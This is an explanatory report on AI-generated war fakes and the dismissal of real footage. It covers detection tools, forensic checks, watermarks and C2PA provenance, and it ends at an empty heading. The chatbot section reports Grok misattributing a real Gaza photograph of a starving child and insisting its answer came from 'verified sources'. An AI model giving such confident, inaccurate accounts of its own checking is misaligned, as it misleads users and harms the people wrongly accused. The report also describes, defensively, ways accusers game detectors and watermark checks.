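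Nobody has made a similar count of real images that people called fake, so fabrication may look like the larger problem partly because researchers have studied it more. Some dismissals have reached huge audiences, such as Jackson Hinkle's 2023 post about the photograph of a burned infant, which drew more than 20 million views. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that includes fact-checkers, listed the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU in March 2026. According to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), one was the claim that Netanyahu was dead and that his videos were AI-generated. The other three were fake or misleading propaganda for Iran, similar propaganda for Israel and the United States, and false images of the Minab school attack. EDMO relied on reports from fact-checkers rather than measured views, but its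 list suggests that a single dismissal can spread as widely as a whole category of fakes.

### Have AI fakes replaced old footage?

In the first weeks of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, most visual deception didn't involve AI. *The visual nature of information warfare* (Hameleers, 2025) examined 156 fact-checked false stories, 67 about Ukraine and 89 about Israel and Palestine, all from the first six weeks after Russia's invasion or the Hamas attack. Fewer than 5 per cent involved fabricated or manipulated visuals. Most used footage taken out of context, such as a 2015 video of a Guatemalan girl burning to death, presented as proof of Palestinian cruelty. Others passed off clips from video games or films as war footage.

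Hameleers chose the stories for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing to the main themes, so the 5 per cent describes the sample rather than what people saw online. Hameleers found no political deepfakes, although the best-known one of the Ukraine war, a fake surrender by Zelensky, appeared in the invasion's third week. The study is good evidence of the methods people used, but not of how common each was.

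Hameleers expected that the finding might need revision as AI tools improved, and later counts do show more use of AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reported figures from AFP, whose fact-checkers had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the Iran war. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* gives the highest estimate, from its own fact-checking team in India.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
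|---|---|---|
| Hameleers | False stories from early in the Ukraine and Gaza wars | Under 5%, including other manipulation |
| Yasur and colleagues, reported by The Jerusalem Post | Fact-checks from the June 2025 war | About 20% |
| EDMO | Fact-checks on all topics, March 2026 | 20% |
| AFP, reported by Al-Monitor | Debunks about the 2026 Iran war | 20–25% |
| Full Fact | Miscaptioned videos and AI images, to 13 March 2026 | 8 of 23 |
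| The Quint | Fact-checks from the first 26 days of the 2026 Iran war | Nearly 50% |

AI has become a normal part of war propaganda. The table shows a rise from under 5 per cent to between a fifth and a half, which is too large to dismiss as a difference in method. The exact rate of growth is uncertain, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate and may be drawn to AI fakes.

Old footage still circulates, however. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reported that AI-generated content was the leading kind of false news for the first time, but most of the false content that Yasur and colleagues examined from the same war was real material taken out of context. AI fakes may have been the most conspicuous kind but not the most common. Full Fact's list from March 2026 also contained almost twice as many miscaptioned videos as AI images.

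### Do AI fakes persuade people better?

Without an image generator, a propagandist would often have used old footage with a false caption instead. The extra harm from AI therefore depends partly on whether a fabricated picture is more convincing than a real one with a false caption.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) reports a December 2023 experiment with 982 American adults. Participants read mock news articles, including one about an invented peace deal between Putin and Zelensky. The false story appeared as text alone, with an AI-generated still picture, or with a real video taken out of context. Participants found it more credible with the video than as text alone, but the version with the AI picture was rarely more credible than either of the others. For a false story about the missing airliner MH370, the format made no difference. Fact-checks lowered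 belief by about the same amount in every format. The experiment did not include AI-generated video, which has since become far more realistic.

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested AI video in an experiment on attitudes to foreign policy. The video changed people's policy preferences no more than a long written account did, and slightly less than a written account with AI-generated pictures. But the researchers were testing whether video would improve survey experiments, so their result may not apply to a clip that viewers mistake for news.

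Other experiments give more reason to worry about fabricated images and video. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, participants were more likely to believe false headlines when the pictures were realistic and seemed to prove the claim. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos of a scandal did substantial damage to reputations, whereas fake text did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage.

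A fake can also mislead people who don't find it convincing. In an experiment by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, reported in *Beyond Credibility*, the 802 participants rated a deepfake of a politician low in credibility but still formed false beliefs from it. Hameleers and Marquart found that false accusations can work in a similar way. No published experiment seems to have compared a fake war video with a false accusation against a real one, so it is unknown which would change more minds.

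### Zelensky's false surrender

On 16 March 2022, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Michigan Public (2022) described it as about a minute long, with passable lip movements but the wrong accent. Viewers quickly noticed problems with the head and voice. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake "wasn't convincing, and he [Zelensky] could reply fast". Meta removed the video from its platforms, and there is no sign that any Ukrainian unit surrendered because of it.

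Ukrainian officials had also spent weeks warning people to expect such videos. Those warnings may have helped, but in experiments, general warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real political videos too. Such warnings could protect soldiers from a false order but also make them hesitate to follow a real one.

Later fakes are harder to answer. Since November 2025, pro-Russian accounts have spread dozens of realistic AI-generated images and videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping during the battle for Pokrovsk, according to GADMO, a German-language fact-checking network. Zelensky could contradict a fake of himself within hours, but invented soldiers can't deny that they surrendered, so fact-checkers have to examine the clips one by one.

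### The gate of Evin Prison

The fake that most successfully deceived professional journalists depicted a real attack. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. A fake six-second black-and-white video that looked like security camera footage showed an explosion destroying the prison gate. *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used the video, and Israel's foreign minister shared it on X.

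DW compared the video with a photograph of the gate from 2023. The same tiles were missing from the wall in both, and the shrubs in the video were bare even though it was June. Somebody had probably used AI to animate the old photograph. The video's poor picture quality made it more plausible as security-camera footage and harder to analyse forensically. The news organisations deleted the video and added notes to their reports.

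*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) traced the video to a network of more than 50 false profiles on X. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18, Tehran time. One of the profiles posted the fake at 12:05, a minute before the earliest real video of the aftermath the researchers found. From 12:36 the network told people that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates. Most of these posts got almost no response, though one drew 46,000 views, and no crowd came to the prison. The researchers concluded that the operators had known about the attack in advance, and that an Israeli government agency or a contractor under its close supervision most likely ran the network.

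The error did not last long. Hany Farid pointed out inconsistencies the next day, and Taouk and Hair (2025) questioned the video for the Australian broadcaster ABC within about a day and a half. The false belief was also limited, because Israel really had hit the prison. According to Alimardani and Gregory, WITNESS received a video of the smoke that day, filmed from a nearby apartment. The fake gave viewers a tidy picture of a gate bursting open in place of an attack that killed 80 people, according to Iranian authorities.

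But the possible harm was much greater than the actual harm. Anyone who believed the network would have walked towards a prison that Israel had bombed less than half an hour earlier. Dismissing real footage as fake could not have done this so early, because there was hardly any real footage yet. People who make fakes don't have to wait for someone to film an attack, so they can shape the public's first impression of it.

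### Is dismissal worse?

A fake video of an explosion in Tel Aviv makes people believe in one more attack during a war that has many. Dismissing authentic footage as fake can hide a real killing, which may benefit the person responsible. It can also hurt the victim's family. The Irish Times (2023) describes two four-year-old boys who lived 23 kilometres apart. Hamas killed Omer in his home in Israel, along with his parents and two sisters. An Israeli air strike killed Omar while he was playing outside in Gaza. Strangers online claimed that the boys had never existed, and pro-Israeli accounts said that a video of Omar's body in a white blanket showed a doll.

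People did not need AI to claim that the real footage was AI-generated, so restrictions on image generators would not have stopped the accusation. That is a good reason to take such dismissals seriously, but it also makes it harder to blame AI for all of the harm.

Individual cases provide strong evidence that dismissals hurt victims, but the evidence that they protect perpetrators is weaker. Satellite images contradicted Russia's account of Bucha within days, and weapons experts had already pointed to an American missile by the time Trump blamed AI for the evidence about Minab. None of the cases from these wars shows that a prosecutor or foreign government held back because somebody had called real footage fake. Such protection is most plausible where few other records exist, as in Iranian cities where security forces searched phones for protest footage.

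### Is fabrication worse?

The case against fabricated footage starts with how much AI-made content fact-checkers handle. In March 2026, 338 of the 1,690 articles published by EDMO's fact-checkers (20%) concerned such content, matching January's record share. Farid told CNN that fakes of the Iran war were "landing hard" and that people believed them. His impression deserves weight, but people also share clips they doubt, and nobody has measured how many viewers were fooled.

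Fabrication also gives people a reason to deny real events. After the attack on the school in Minab, Atkinson (2026) identified a fake picture of wrapped bodies by the duplicates in it in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*. The Iranian embassy in Austria had posted an AI-generated image of a schoolbag. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the regime had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that exposing those fakes helped people who denied the bombing. If most doubt began this way, dismissal would largely be a side effect of fabrication, and fewer fakes would mean fewer dismissals.

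Sudan is a problem for this argument, because people there rejected real videos of Hemedti before many Sudanese deepfakes existed. Knowing that such fakes were possible was enough. Mohamed concludes that the danger in Sudan comes more from what people are ready to believe than from the number of deepfakes. But Mohamed also describes a fake that did mislead people. In March 2024 somebody used AI to make a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. It was openly declared to be AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic, and national television promoted it.

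The number of fakes is also a poor guide to how much damage they do. In the June 2025 war, 90 per cent of the AI-generated content that Yasur and colleagues examined served Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. Most false content in that war exaggerated military power rather than accusing the enemy of crimes. A viewer who believed it might overestimate Iran's missiles, which could cause panic in Tel Aviv or false confidence in Tehran. Believing a story about an invented massacre could be more dangerous, because it might lead people to support revenge. Hameleers found many false stories of this kind about Gaza, mostly made from real footage, and argues that they help to justify violence, though the study could not test this.

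### Are both minor beside partisanship and censorship?

Pictures may matter less than either argument assumes. Most people who follow a distant war have already chosen a side. One Sudanese commenter even defended the order in the fake recording of Burhan. In Hameleers and Marquart's experiment, doubt about the video did not change support for the policy it promoted. If opinions change this little, believing a fake or rejecting a real clip may have few consequences.

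This argument works best for people far from the fighting. An Iranian deciding whether to leave home after a warning needs to know whether the warning is real, whatever their politics. Ismail's potential donors also had a practical decision to make. Years of images of cruel enemies and lying victims may help to create partisanship itself, and the experiments can't measure that because they usually involve one or two exposures.

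Withholding images may do more damage than fabricating footage or dismissing real footage, because it prevents people from seeing evidence at all. During the 2026 war, the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies denied acting on government orders, so this may not have been censorship, but journalists still lost access to the images.

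Such restrictions make fakes and dismissals harder to correct. The *Tehran Times* published an AI-altered satellite image that seemed to show a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Anyone with a current satellite image could have checked it quickly, and could also have confirmed a real photograph of damage. After a two-week delay, most people will have stopped paying attention.

Fear of fakes can also give governments an excuse for censorship. Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without evidence, accused Western media of coordinating with Tehran. Brendan Carr, chair of the American broadcasting regulator, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their war coverage. Mohamed warns that authoritarian leaders could likewise use deepfakes to justify restricting free speech. Censorship may therefore be a larger problem than either fabricated footage or the dismissal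 of authentic footage, but both still matter because each can make censorship easier to defend.

### Why the two harms can't be added or ranked

Adding the two harms together would count some of the damage twice. When Iran's judiciary used an AI-generated video of prisoners to discredit real evidence from the prisons, the resulting doubt was a harm from both fabrication and dismissal. In another case, described by Hameleers, somebody added a fabricated soundtrack to real CNN footage so that the network seemed to be staging an attack. The altered clip was meant to make people dismiss real reporting.

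Suspicion also has benefits that a simple total doesn't show. Suppose a viewer sees 800 real clips and 200 fakes, believes 100 of the fakes and rejects 40 of the real clips. After several well-known fakes are exposed, the viewer grows more suspicious, and now believes only 40 of the fakes but rejects 160 of the real clips. The viewer believes 60 fewer fakes but rejects 120 more real clips. This change does more good than harm only if believing a fake is, on average, more than twice as harmful as rejecting a real clip.

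How the two harms compare depends on the decision being made. Someone who ignores a real warning of an air strike may die, while someone who obeys a fake one may only make a wasted journey. For a government considering retaliation over a video of a massacre, believing a fake could be the deadlier mistake. A court deciding whether to convict a soldier has to consider both the accused and the victims.

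Newsrooms face the same choice with less at stake in each picture. In March 2026, *Der Spiegel* removed several very likely AI-generated images from its Iran coverage. They had come through the photo agency ABACA, and other German outlets were affected too. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them as such. An editor who then refused everything from ABACA would avoid some fakes but also lose the agency's authentic photographs.

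## Can detection tools and forensic analysis show that a video is real?

Detection tools and forensic analysis are both better at finding signs of fabrication than at showing that a recording is authentic. An editor who wants to keep an agency's authentic photographs without publishing its fakes has to check each file. A detector returns a result in seconds, whereas a forensic examination takes longer and needs an expert.

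### How a detector reaches a score

Developers train a detector on a large collection of images or videos labelled as real or AI-generated. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its output is usually high for the AI-generated examples and low for the real ones. To assess a new video, it typically takes a sample of frames, performs the same calculation on their pixels or on the changes between them, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The tool labels a video as AI-generated if it scores above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

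A score of 0.97 means the file resembles the AI-generated training examples much more than the real ones. It does not mean the file has a 97 per cent chance of being fake, because that also depends on how common fakes are and how closely the training examples match the file. The 96.9 per cent score for Netanyahu's café video was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Fact-checkers often find such scores hard to interpret, as anlen and Wojciak report.

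Detection software learns from examples which differences separate real videos from fake ones, so it can learn the wrong differences. Liang and colleagues found an example in Skyra, a detector that examines 16 frames of a video along with the time at which each appears. They made two sets of fakes with the same generator, starting frames and prompts. One version of Skyra caught 34 per cent of the fakes when their lengths varied, but 96 per cent when they all lasted about five seconds. In Skyra's training data, whether a clip ended at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether it was real or fake, so the detector had probably learned to use length as a clue.

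The researchers then replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Skyra's advantage on five-second clips almost disappeared, but the share of real clips it wrongly flagged rose from 13 to 45 per cent. A user who saw only the final score could not have known how heavily it depended on the way the software labelled the frames.

### What forensic examiners check

A forensic examiner looks for anything in the file that contradicts how light, cameras and sound behave. For example, the examiner can draw a line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it. If the sun is the only light source, all such lines in a photograph should meet at a single point, which may lie outside the picture. If the line for one person misses that point, somebody may have added the person. Perspective gives a similar test, because the parallel edges of a straight street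 should converge on one vanishing point.

Other tests concern the camera and the file. The pixels of a camera's sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, which leaves a faint noise pattern in the camera's pictures. An examiner who has the camera, or enough other pictures from it, can look for the same pattern in a disputed file. Cameras and apps also discard detail when they compress a picture to save it, each in its own way. An object pasted in from another picture may therefore show different compression traces from its surroundings.

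Analysts can also compare the sound with the image. Light from an explosion reaches the camera almost at once, while the sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre. If the bang comes at the same moment as a flash that is clearly a kilometre away, somebody may have added or moved the sound.

A contradiction can be strong evidence of manipulation once the examiner has ruled out innocent explanations, such as a second light source. Consistency is weaker evidence that a video is real, because a careful forger or a good generator can get the shadows right. A noise pattern that matches a particular camera is more useful because it ties the file to a device, but that camera could have filmed actors or a screen playing a fake.

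Imitations are easier to recognise when you know what these methods produce. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who examined the supposed heatmaps of the Niloofar Square photographs for anlen and Alimardani, said that detectors for AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture. Maps of suspicious patches are more typical of tests for older kinds of editing, such as inserting an object with Photoshop. The account that attacked the *New York Times* photograph of a Tehran crowd also posted a "normal map" as proof. Normal maps, which graphics programmers use to simulate how light falls on a surface, can't detect AI.

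### Why war footage is difficult

Detectors and examiners often depend on fine detail, which war footage loses as people share it. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a real frame with an AI-generated one before and after 20 simulated reposts on social networks. At first, the fake had faint, scattered noise in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After the reposts, this noise had disappeared and both frames had similar compression marks.

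WaveRep, a detector that looks for this kind of noise, scored 0.93 before reposting and close to 0.5 after five reposts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. In a different simulation of social media sharing, Liang and colleagues found that the average share of fakes caught by specially trained AI models fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent.

Compression, which hides fakes, can also make real footage look fake, as can darkness, smoke and camera faults. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on real videos in which the lens kept refocusing, fast objects looked skewed, colours fringed at the edges or dim light produced grainy noise. D3, one of the best detectors, wrongly flagged these videos as fake more often than ordinary real ones, by 39 percentage points. A phone video of an air strike at night could easily have several of these faults at once.

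Phones also reduce noise, sharpen edges and often merge several exposures before saving a picture, so even an unedited file is a processed version of what the sensor recorded. AI sharpening may also invent detail. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to contain some AI-based alteration or improvement. If they are right, a detector that looks for traces of AI will be of little use unless it can distinguish cosmetic changes from changes to what the picture shows.

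Detectors' training examples also often differ from war footage. Wojciak and anlen point out that many detectors analyse faces and so do not work on explosions, fires or night-time operations. In June 2025, WITNESS's response force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had made by filming a monitor playing security-camera footage. This had removed the original metadata and obscured the traces that detectors look for. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video because it had blurred areas and a red circle that somebody had added to point out a detail.

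Detectors may also work worse for some people than for others. anlen and Wojciak report that popular training datasets consist largely of white faces, and that tools have been more likely to label footage of people who are not white as fake. In Sudan, the experts could not reach a conclusion about a leaked walkie-talkie recording in which military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) explains that the tools had not been trained on walkie-talkie audio.

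### Tests on real war and crisis footage

In spring 2026, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard on 15 authentic images related to the Iran war, taken from news organisations and Google Earth (*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, 2026). They also asked AI tools to improve the lighting in each image and blur unnecessary parts of the background.

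| Detector | Authentic images flagged as AI | Lightly edited copies flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% |

The five tools together got 13 per cent of their verdicts on authentic images wrong. The figures for individual tools are rough because each is based on only 15 images. A detector that made no mistakes in this test could still wrongly flag up to a fifth of such images.

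The two tools with no false positives also did worst on pictures whose content Blachez and colleagues had changed with AI, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship. Sightengine missed 10 of these 15 fakes. Its founder said that its basic model is meant to detect pictures that AI has fully generated or heavily edited, and that the company sells other models for lighter edits. The tools therefore disagreed partly because they used different definitions of an AI-generated image, which most users would not know.

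Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on video. They collected 10,000 clips, about 30 per cent of them real, and put them all through simulated reposting. Just over half of the source videos showed crime, disasters, surveillance footage or war. At their default settings, the 18 detectors made very different kinds of mistake, as six of them show:

| Detector | Real clips flagged as AI | AI-generated or altered clips caught |
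|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 100% | 100% |
| SPLIT | 68% | 81% |
| D3 | 44% | 74% |
| Skyra-RL | 2.5% | 28% |
| WaveRep | 0.5% | 12% |
| RINE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

FIRE labelled every clip as fake, and RINE labelled almost every clip as real. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers adjusted each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of real clips. The best detector then caught 14 per cent of the fakes. Several detectors that produce written explanations also caught fewer fakes when the clips showed wars or disasters, perhaps because poor picture quality and chaotic movement are normal in authentic footage of such events.

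Tests on Liang and colleagues' collection of real crisis videos gave similar results. Three specially trained models wrongly flagged between 6 and 51 per cent of the real clips as AI-generated, depending on the model and how it received the frames. The researchers also tested seven conventional detectors on videos from nine AI generators. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator combinations, the detector tended to give the real clips higher "fake" scores than the AI-generated ones.

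These results show that a single detector is unreliable on this kind of material. They don't give a false positive rate for war video in general, because neither study reported war footage separately and both used simulated sharing. The studies mostly tested research software, and a commercial tool might do better. Checking by eye isn't a solution either, since 13 AI specialists did no better than 212 students when Liu and colleagues showed them 22 of their clips.

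### One false flag among many tools

Even a detector much better than these can wrongly flag many clips when most footage is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real ones. It correctly flags 95 clips and wrongly flags 45, so almost a third of the flagged clips are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, its maker could still truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, but the detector would flag about 10 clips correctly and 50 wrongly.

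People who want to discredit a real clip can also try several tools and post only the result they like. If five tools each wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given real clip is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower if the same smoke or compression tends to fool several tools at once, but a second tool is then more likely to agree with any false flag.

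In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Junade Ali (2026) ran 200 real photographs through four detectors and a watermark check. One detector wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the photographs as AI-generated and another flagged 11 per cent, while the other three checks made no errors. In total, 28 per cent of the photographs received at least one false flag, almost exactly the share expected if the errors were independent, and only 2 per cent received two or more.

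In a larger test of three of the detectors on 2,000 real photographs, 33 were wrongly labelled AI-generated by at least two detectors. About 19 would be expected if the detectors' errors were independent. The photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, so it is very unlikely that any were AI-generated, but the results are not a good guide to how the detectors would perform on modern phone footage of a war.

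Between 6 and 10 of the 15 authentic war images in NewsGuard's test must have been wrongly flagged as AI-generated by at least one of the five tools. An accuser who tried all five would have found a false result to cite against at least 40 per cent of the images.

An honest checker can reduce the problem by requiring at least two tools to flag a clip and by reporting every result. In the example with five tools, the chance of two or more false flags on a real clip is about 2 per cent. Ali's five checks identified 92 per cent of AI-generated images under this rule, compared with 98 per cent when one flag was enough. But this works only if readers can see the results the accuser left out.

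### Why "no sign of AI" does not mean "authentic"

If a detector misses most fakes, passing it is only weak evidence that a clip is real. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 100 of them synthetic, the best detector from Liu and colleagues' test, with its false positive rate fixed at 1 per cent, would accept 891 real clips and 86 fakes. Passing would raise the chance that a clip is real only from 90 to 91 per cent.

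A better detector would give stronger evidence that AI did not make the file, but it would still correctly pass staged scenes and old footage with false captions, since those are not AI-generated. Hany Farid's analyses of imagery of the charred infant and the Rafah aid site had the same limit.

Wojciak and anlen describe a leaked phone call in which a Georgian clergyman seemed to withdraw his support for protesters. Fact-checkers wanted to know whether AI had made the recording and whether the voice was his, since a human impersonator would leave no trace of AI. Comparing the recording with authentic samples of the clergyman's speech could help answer both questions, but such samples may not exist for an ordinary witness to a war.

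Proving that nobody manipulated a file is also harder than finding one sign that somebody did. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana claimed that a video of his speech was a deepfake, WITNESS's experts concluded that it was authentic. The most persuasive evidence was the scene itself. It included a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, and several cameras had filmed it. anlen wrote in 2025 that such an event was "almost virtually impossible to fake". That may change as generators improve, but a forger would still have to make several recordings agree with one another.

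### WITNESS's unresolved cases

Experience with these cases led WITNESS to publish TRIED, short for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection", in 2025. TRIED is a checklist for evaluating detection tools, though WITNESS calls it a benchmark, and it contains no test files. The criteria include whether a tool works on the noisy, compressed files that people share, explains its results, and is usable and affordable for the people who need it. They also cover fair performance across languages and groups, regular updates, and how well the tool fits into a wider verification process.

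According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36 per cent of the cases its response force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons including poor file quality and unrepresentative training data. The report drew on more than 40 cases. If the percentage is based on about that many, it represents around 15 cases and is only a rough estimate.

The 36 per cent refers to files that experts said were too poor to judge, not to mistakes, and it isn't specific to war footage. But the force's experts have better tools than most of the public, so a free website probably won't give viewers a clear answer about every clip.

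In a Mexican case that anlen describes, journalists submitted two versions of a picture of President López Obrador to several public detectors, which contradicted one another. One labelled the original as manipulated. WITNESS's experts, using more advanced tools, concluded that the other version was a fake. In a Ukrainian case, pro-Russian accounts linked Ukraine's army to Nazism using an image of a soldier who had lost several limbs. The experts' tools also gave conflicting results, so the experts had to trace related accounts and find similar images.

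### Asking a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts on X from the first days of the June 2025 war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. An AI-generated video of a bombed airport, made to look like a news report in Azeri, drew almost 7 million views. Grok told some users that the video probably showed real damage and others that it was probably not authentic, sometimes minutes apart.

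NPR then sent other chatbots photos and videos that supposedly showed the war, The Public's Radio reported that month. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from this war, but attributed it to other military operations. Claude said it could not authenticate the material, which was the least informative answer but also the safest. NPR's test was too small to rank the chatbots, and all of them have changed since.

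Two months later, a chatbot misidentified a real photograph from Gaza. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes the picture, which AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa took in Gaza City on 2 August. It shows Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Her mother told AFP that Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. When users asked Grok about the photograph, it identified the child as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. Because of this error, people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

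When users challenged the answer, Grok responded that it was based on "verified sources". Its replies eventually acknowledged the error, but it gave the same wrong answer the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, even though Mistral had trained it partly on AFP's articles. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not normally change the model behind it, so the next user may get the same wrong answer.

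Grok's answers were persuasive partly because they were specific. When it mistook another photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza for a picture from Iraq, it named a Reuters photographer and an exact date, according to AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. Such details look like the result of a search, but they still need checking, which a reader can do by looking for the photograph in Reuters' archive.

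The problem continued in the 2026 Iran war. Accounts that supported the Iranian government shared footage of an old Israeli strike on Gaza as if it showed Iranian missiles hitting Israel. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that Grok identified it as recent footage from Tehran. A user who trusted Grok would have replaced one false caption with another.

### Why a chatbot's verdict is not forensic evidence

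A language model produces text that is likely given its training, the question and the image. It can write that the shadows are inconsistent without having measured a shadow. Another examiner can't repeat the analysis, because the model may not have done one, and it may answer the same question differently another time.

Changing only the form of the question can reverse a model's verdict. Liang and colleagues asked general-purpose models about the same clips in several ways. The smallest version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 caught 20 per cent of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict, and 98 per cent when asked to assess five aspects of the clip first. Its overall judgements remained close to guesswork, so the higher figure did not reflect greater skill. In almost every complete answer, it gave all five aspects the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, also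 did this in 55 per cent of its answers, so a list of five reasons may not represent five separate checks.

GPT-5.5 was more consistent, but only because it labelled nearly everything real. It accepted more than 99 per cent of the real clips and detected no more than about 4 per cent of the fakes. If it labels a real bombing video authentic, the answer is correct but provides almost no evidence that the video is real. Gemini detected just over half of the fakes and, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the real clips. Newer models may do better, but they would first need to pass the same kind of test.

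Chatbots can still help people who can check their answers. Farid told NPR that he uses them to recognise objects, building styles and the types of car common in a place. An investigator can compare their suggestions with a map or street photograph. He warned against asking them whether an image or video is real. When California's governor shared a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in 2025, some people submitted it to ChatGPT, which labelled it fake. Farid's team later authenticated it.

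### What a watermark can establish

A watermark check looks for a signal that an AI company put into its output. Google's SynthID changes an image in ways people can't see, and matching software later searches for the pattern. The mark is part of the picture, so it can survive some editing and compression, unlike a label in the file's metadata. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in 2026.

Ali's results show that a missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. OpenAI's checking tool found no SynthID watermark in any of the 200 real photographs, which suggests a false positive rate below about 2 per cent. But it found one in only 36 of 200 images that X users had said were made with OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI seems to have begun adding the watermark on 25 April 2026, after people had posted most of those images, but the tool found it in only about two-thirds of the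 55 posted from that date on.

An AI watermark is good evidence that a participating company's AI made or altered the file. A missing watermark shows very little about whether a war photograph is authentic, because many fakes also lack one. A fake may come from another company's generator or predate the watermark, or somebody may have removed the mark.

A positive result also does not show how much of the content AI changed. The enhanced pictures of the American pilot and the Erbil fire that Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick examined both carried the mark, although the events were real.

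Young and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a watermark works may also be able to add a forged one to a real photograph. An easier method, which requires no forgery, is to give a real photograph to an image generator, ask for a close copy, and run a watermark check or a detector on the copy. The tool correctly identifies the copy as AI-generated, and the accuser presents that result as proof that the original is fake. To answer the accusation, a checker has to find the original photograph and show that the accuser tested a different file.

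## Can records of origin protect footage before it is challenged?

A photographer with a signed original could quickly answer an accuser who had tested an AI-made copy. The main standard for records of origin is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA attaches a signed history, called Content Credentials, to a photograph, video or sound recording. A camera with C2PA makes this record at the moment of capture, whereas a forensic examiner usually starts work after somebody has challenged a file.

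### One video from phone to viewer

Suppose a woman films a bombed apartment block on a phone that supports C2PA. When she stops recording, the camera app calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on all the data in the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first file's hash.

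The app then writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file that includes its hash, the kind of device and app that made it, and the time. To protect the manifest, the phone adds a digital signature, which it calculates from the manifest and a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. A certificate from a trusted organisation confirms that the public key belongs to an approved camera or app.

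*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google records the origin of photographs taken on its Pixel 10 phones. A security chip creates and stores the private key used for signing. Google issues a certificate only after confirming that the request comes from a genuine phone and camera app, but it doesn't ask who owns the phone. The phone also has a clock that its owner can't change, so it can add a signed time without an internet connection, as long as it stays switched on. This would be useful in a war, when governments often cut the network.

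If a woman who filmed a video trims the opening seconds to remove her own voice before posting it, the old hash no longer matches the file. If her editing app supports C2PA, it records the edit, links a new manifest to the old one and signs the result. Google Photos does this for edits made with AI tools and with ordinary ones such as cropping. A viewer can then see that the video was edited, but not necessarily what the missing seconds contained.

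Social networks normally compress a video on upload, which changes the file again. To keep the history intact, the network has to read the record, then sign a new one for the compressed copy. If it discards the record, viewers receive an unsigned video.

If the record survives, the viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted organisations. Most people will see only the platform's summary of the result. YouTube shows the words "Captured with a camera" on some videos, but viewers have to expand the description to find them.

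### What a valid credential proves

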